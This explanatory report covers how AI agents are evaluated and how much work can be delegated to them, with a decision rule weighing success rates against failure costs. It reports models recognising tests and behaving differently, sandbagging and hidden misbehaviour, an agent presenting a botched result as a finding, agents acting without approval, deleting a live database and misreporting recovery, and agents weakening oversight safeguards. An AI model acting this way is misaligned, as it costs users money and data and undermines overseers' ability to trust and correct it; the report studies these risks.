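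These experiments can also overstate what a customer would get. McFadyen and colleagues let the agent submit multiple answers and counted the task as solved if any was right. In half the runs, the software told the agent whether each answer was correct, which no customer could do without already knowing the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. When the team counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

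In an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. Safeguards can also lower a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how some test questions triggered Claude Fable 5's protections in June 2026. Depending on the setup, Fable 5 refused or the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Evaluators reported two different measurements as Fable 5's score. Some tried to measure the model alone, while others included the refusals and substitutions because users would encounter them too.

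AISI now tests models at several token budgets and reports a curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower limit on the model's ability. Finding the maximum takes many tokens, because in AISI's cybersecurity tests each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Going from 50 million tokens to 400 million would add only three such gains. A flat curve may also start rising again with a better scaffold.

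### Models that recognise a test

Developers increasingly find that models can tell when they are being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, such as opportunities for blackmail, because the model had clearly recognised them as tests. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and said the model did not always state it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near the level of US models within a few months.

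A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, and one informal experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with an obvious but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and these figures cover one task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

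OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its score moved substantially in opposite directions depending on whether it was told the correct purpose or an incorrect one.

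The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added told the model both that it was in a test and that the test measured its behaviour. If a model acts on what it thinks the testers want, it will look safer than it is when it guesses right and less safe when it guesses wrong. So testers can't correct a score just by assuming that awareness improves behaviour.

Testers can make staged tasks more realistic or compare them with real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the differences between the two directly. But records of real use are scarce before release, and they contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that developers most want to test.

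### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also fail tests on purpose so that it appears less capable or less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators have looked for sandbagging and found little sign of it so far. METR concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, relying on both the AI review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1.

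Both findings depend on the model revealing its misbehaviour in its reasoning or actions. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to hide it. OpenAI reduces this risk by not training its models to make their reasoning look good. METR says ordinary testing before release can't settle whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, because answering that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

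### Reading a reported score

Suppose a company advertises an agent that completed 94% of 50 office tasks. If the agent ran each task once, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 84% to 98%. If the company instead allowed three attempts at each task and counted the best, the agent might succeed in only 61% of single runs and in all three runs on only 23% of tasks. A reader should therefore first check how many different tasks were tested, how many times each was run, and whether success means one pass, every pass or partial credit.

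The tested agent should also match the one being sold, with the same model version, scaffold, safeguards and token budget, and the test should be recent.

A careful report also gives the score of an agent that does nothing, and explains how the testers checked passing runs for reward hacking and how they scored the runs where they found it. Letting outsiders read the tasks and some of the runs is another good sign. Reports often leave some of this out. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that none met all of their reporting standards, and that the developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design.

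## How do agents perform in real work, and what can safely be handed to them?

OpenAI publishes figures on how agents perform on the real jobs its researchers give them. In October 2026, each researcher's agents together ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These jobs involve unfinished code and unstated expectations, which most benchmarks leave out, so the results are closer to what an employer would see. The results are also harder to interpret, because nobody fixed the tasks or defined success in advance.

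### How often agents finish jobs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how the company estimated success. OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of how each task had turned out, and grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can distort the result. If 100 tasks include 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain cases, this method gives a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

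A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier* and an updated method. It estimates the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
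| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. The monitoring figure would be more informative if we knew how often training runs have problems, since an agent that always reports that everything is fine will be right whenever nothing has gone wrong.

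OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the doubling from 23% to 46% does not mean that agents became twice as good. For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on serving jobs, but monitoring grew from a fifth to half of the jobs researchers delegated, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52%.

People can also become more ambitious, which lowers the rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside and outside the company. The share of individual users who had asked at least once for work that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

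Agents also finish many tasks with human help, which a count of unaided successes leaves out. In the September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was still true in October, agents finished more than 70% of such tasks, with or without help. This is a rough estimate because the two reports use different methods, but it suggests that agents get much more done with a supervisor than alone.

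According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A task that needed one correction could count for Claude at Anthropic and against Codex at OpenAI, so we can't use the two companies' percentages to judge whose agents are better.

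OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly even though the agents fail at more than half of the longer jobs. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. OpenAI's interviewees also complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers like these can usually recognise a bad result, so an unreliable agent is more useful to them than to someone who can't.

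### Why 65% is still a failed task

Epoch AI tested whether six leading models could do tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Graders used a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

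In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on all of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. Completing the last 35% may therefore take a person much more than 35% of the time needed for the whole task, and the person first has to find out which parts are wrong.

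GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes in a pilot experiment it had to run on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. For example, suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly when it has enough tokens. If 22% of its runs are cut short at random and counted as wrong, its score falls to 55%. The mistake would have been easy to miss, because the result would look plausible in the report and a reviewer would have to open a few of the failed runs to see that they contained no answers.

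Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design was easier to spot. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it cluttered its graph with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. But on a basic chart-making task, Fable 5.1 usually produced acceptable work on its first attempt. Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

Removing a task once agents can do it makes sense for a test of what remains difficult, but it also keeps the average score down. Someone who looked only at the remaining tasks would underestimate how much agents now do at Epoch.

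In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on Epoch's tasks. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A leading benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a model is ready to take over a job, and employers should try it on their own work first.

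### Do company records contradict METR's chart?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's time horizons are a very poor guide to real work. He compares the 80% horizons that forecasters derive from METR's chart with company records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. METR calculates horizons from timed tasks, most of which a program can score. Naam thinks the need for automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messier work in real jobs, even in computer science.

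Naam's comparisons use two kinds of forecast. One converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an estimated METR horizon. The other comes from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how AI might quickly surpass people. The table shows how many times longer each predicted horizon is than the company's internal one.

| Prediction at 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Converted index score, same models | 33 times | 41 times |
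| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Converted index score, best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

From the last row, the company horizons work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI (26.7 hours divided by 133) and about 9 minutes for Google (26.7 hours divided by 177). Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

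Critics can fairly object that the largest ratios compare an extrapolation with data from other models. Naam's 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement. The first row is a fairer comparison because both sides use the same models. If OpenAI's horizon is again 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 puts the predicted horizon at about 6.6 hours. That is close to the 80% horizon of eight hours implied by METR's November result, if the 50% horizon is a working week and the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long. So the extrapolation may explain why Naam gets 133 rather than 33, but it leaves most of the 33 unexplained.

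Another objection is that the companies and METR measure success differently. METR's agents get complete instructions, so they shouldn't need to ask for anything. If an OpenAI researcher forgets to mention a file and supplies it ten minutes later, the agent no longer counts as having worked unaided. The human completion times may also differ, because METR's reflect someone new to the project. If OpenAI's reflect people who know the code, the same job would look shorter in its records.

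Some of the jobs in company records may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a mistake, or to use data that no longer exists. If a fifth of all jobs are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and an agent that makes any mistakes has no 80% horizon. Naam answers this criticism, along with doubts about the index and the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data he used.

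OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of how much impossible jobs could matter. The calculation uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two groups, as typical task lengths and fits a logistic curve like METR's to the two success rates. Repeating it on the assumption that 15% or 30% of jobs of every length were impossible gives the horizons for the remaining jobs.

| Share of impossible jobs | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
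|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
| 15% | 1 h 5 min | 3 h 31 min | 17 min | 34 min |
| 30% | 1 h 29 min | 5 h 39 min | 25 min | 1 h 18 min |

If none of the jobs were impossible, the 80% horizon in October was 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. It had barely grown since March, while the 50% horizon had more than doubled. That would support his point about slow growth and mean that agents were becoming able to do longer jobs, but not dependably. If 30% of the jobs were impossible, however, the 80% horizon for the rest tripled over the same period, reaching about a fifth of the predicted 6.6 hours.

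These horizons are very uncertain. The curve always fits two points exactly, so the fit can't show whether its shape is right, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks behind the data. The 79% success rate for monitoring means at most 21% of those jobs were impossible, but the share could be higher in other kinds of work.

Researchers' choice of which jobs to delegate could bias the comparison in either direction. They may keep the quick, easy jobs and delegate the awkward ones, which would make agents look worse, or delegate only what they expect to work, which would make agents look better. METR avoids this bias by giving every model the same tasks.

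Naam's warning against using METR's chart to predict how long an agent can work unsupervised in a company is well supported. Even the most favorable row of the table has an 80% horizon of little over an hour. Two companies' records can't settle his stronger claim, that the chart is badly wrong about how fast AI is improving, because the answer depends too much on how many jobs were impossible and how the assignments changed. OpenAI could do a lot to resolve the dispute by having people attempt a random sample of the jobs that agents failed.

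### When one failure costs more than many successes

A success rate counts a badly worded email and a deleted database as one failure each, so someone deciding what to delegate also needs to know how bad a failure could be. Two incidents from 2025 show why this matters.

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without his approval, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making a purchase. The most he could lose from the mistake was the price of the order.

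In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent experimenting with one could not damage the other.

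Both agents exceeded their instructions, but the resulting losses were very different. Risking $31 can be worthwhile if an agent saves hours of shopping, while losing a company's only customer records could outweigh years of saved work. In both cases an instruction or a trained habit was supposed to stop the agent, but no software enforced it when the agent made the purchase or the deletion.

Newer agents still carry this kind of risk. Two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an EconoTimes article on an incident report OpenAI published on 20 October 2026. Such a failure can be worse than it first looks because it makes later failures harder to notice.

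### A rule for deciding what to delegate

A simple calculation can combine how often an agent fails with how much its failures cost. Let p be the agent's success rate on this kind of job, V the value of a success, and C the cost of a failure that nobody notices in time. Without review, the average value of delegating one job is

pV − (1 − p)C.

Now suppose a person reviews each result at a cost of R and catches a share d of the failures. If a caught failure does no harm and the reviewer never rejects good work, the average value is

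pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)C − R.

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time at a job worth $100, and an unnoticed failure costs $1,000, delegating the job without review loses money. On average, the successes contribute $80 per job and the failures cost $200, for a net loss of $120. A review that costs $30 and catches 90% of failures reduces the average cost of failures to $20, which leaves a gain of $30 per job ($80 − $20 − $30).

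With the same value and costs, the best choice depends on the success rate:

| Success rate | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 65% | Do not delegate |
| 65% to 97% | Delegate and review every result |
| Above 97% | Delegate without review |

An agent with a 92% success rate would bring a small gain even without review, since the break-even point is 91%. Reviewing its work would still be better, because each review costs 30 and prevents an average loss of 72.

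Delegating a job to an agent can be profitable without being the best option. If an employee could do the same job dependably at a cost of 60, the company would gain 40, which is more than the 30 it gains from the agent. If the employee's time costs 80, the agent is the better choice. This is why agents can be useful for work that nobody would otherwise have time to do, even when they are worse at it than people.

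### Three jobs

The next table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to three jobs. It shows how a low success rate can be acceptable in one job and a very high one inadequate in another.

| | Rearranging a copy of a presentation | Rewriting a program whose old version still runs | Updating addresses in a live database without a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 60% | 99% |
| Value of a success | 20 | 100 | 100 |
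| Cost of an unnoticed failure | 10 | 300 | 20,000 |
| Cost of review | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Failures caught | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Average value without review | +14 | −60 | −101 |
| Average value with review | +11 | +49 | +49 |

The presentation job is reversible because the agent works on a copy and someone can return to the original, so a separate review would take more effort than it saves. Epoch's basic charts don't need a separate review either, since whoever uses a chart will probably notice if it is unacceptable.

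The program can be checked by software that runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. This takes little effort and catches nearly all failures. Even an agent that succeeds only 25% of the time, OpenAI's figure for serving code, would gain about 9 per job. But the check has to be as good as the table assumes, and automatic checks often accept wrong work. If the check caught only half of the failures, the 60% agent would lose 5 on average.

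The address update is irreversible, and without review it loses money even though the agent succeeds 99 times out of 100. The review helps only if it happens before the agent runs the command, since a review the next morning still costs money but can't restore the addresses. The Rundown AI describes a better arrangement at Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

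The result for the database also depends heavily on the success rate. At 97%, the average gain with review falls from 49 to 7, and at 96% it becomes a loss of 14. By the rule of three, even 100 test runs without a failure would show only that the success rate is probably above 97%. A company without this evidence should assume a lower rate for irreversible work, or change the job so that a failure does less damage.

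An average is also misleading when a company could not survive one bad failure. Suppose an unnoticed mistake costs 50,000 instead of 20,000. The rule still gives a gain of 19 with review, but a firm with reserves of 30,000 would risk bankruptcy for that gain. Such a firm should first decide the largest loss it can bear, then rule out any job that could lose more, even if the average result is a gain.

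### Where the numbers come from

A company can best estimate the success rate from a record of its own jobs, kept separately for each kind of work. OpenAI's overall figures would be a poor guide to either monitoring or serving code, and a public benchmark would probably be worse. The agent's stated confidence can't replace this record, because current agents are bad at telling which of their results are wrong.

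People can easily overestimate how many failures their reviews catch. They can check by planting known mistakes in some of the work and counting how many the reviewers notice. Reviewers should have the underlying files and runs as well as the agent's summary, because the summary can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra, for example, presented a mistake as a discovery in its account of its pilot experiment.

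Review also takes time that people may not have. Agents at OpenAI produce 5.7 workdays of activity, or about 46 hours, for each researcher's eight-hour day. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten minutes for each of those hours. Adding agents therefore does not always produce more usable work, and a company may gain more by delegating jobs that are quick to check than by delegating the longest jobs an agent can sometimes finish.

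Mistakes can get through even when experts can check the work. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Readers could still discard or correct what they had read, but if the error had been in a program that was already paying invoices, fixing the program would not have recovered the money.

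Limiting the damage from a failure is often easier than making the agent more reliable. A payment limit of $50, enforced by the bank, would cap the loss from one unapproved grocery order, and a limit on total spending would cap the loss from many. A company can give the agent a copy of a database to work on and withhold the password for the live system. These restrictions work even if the agent misinterprets or ignores its instructions.
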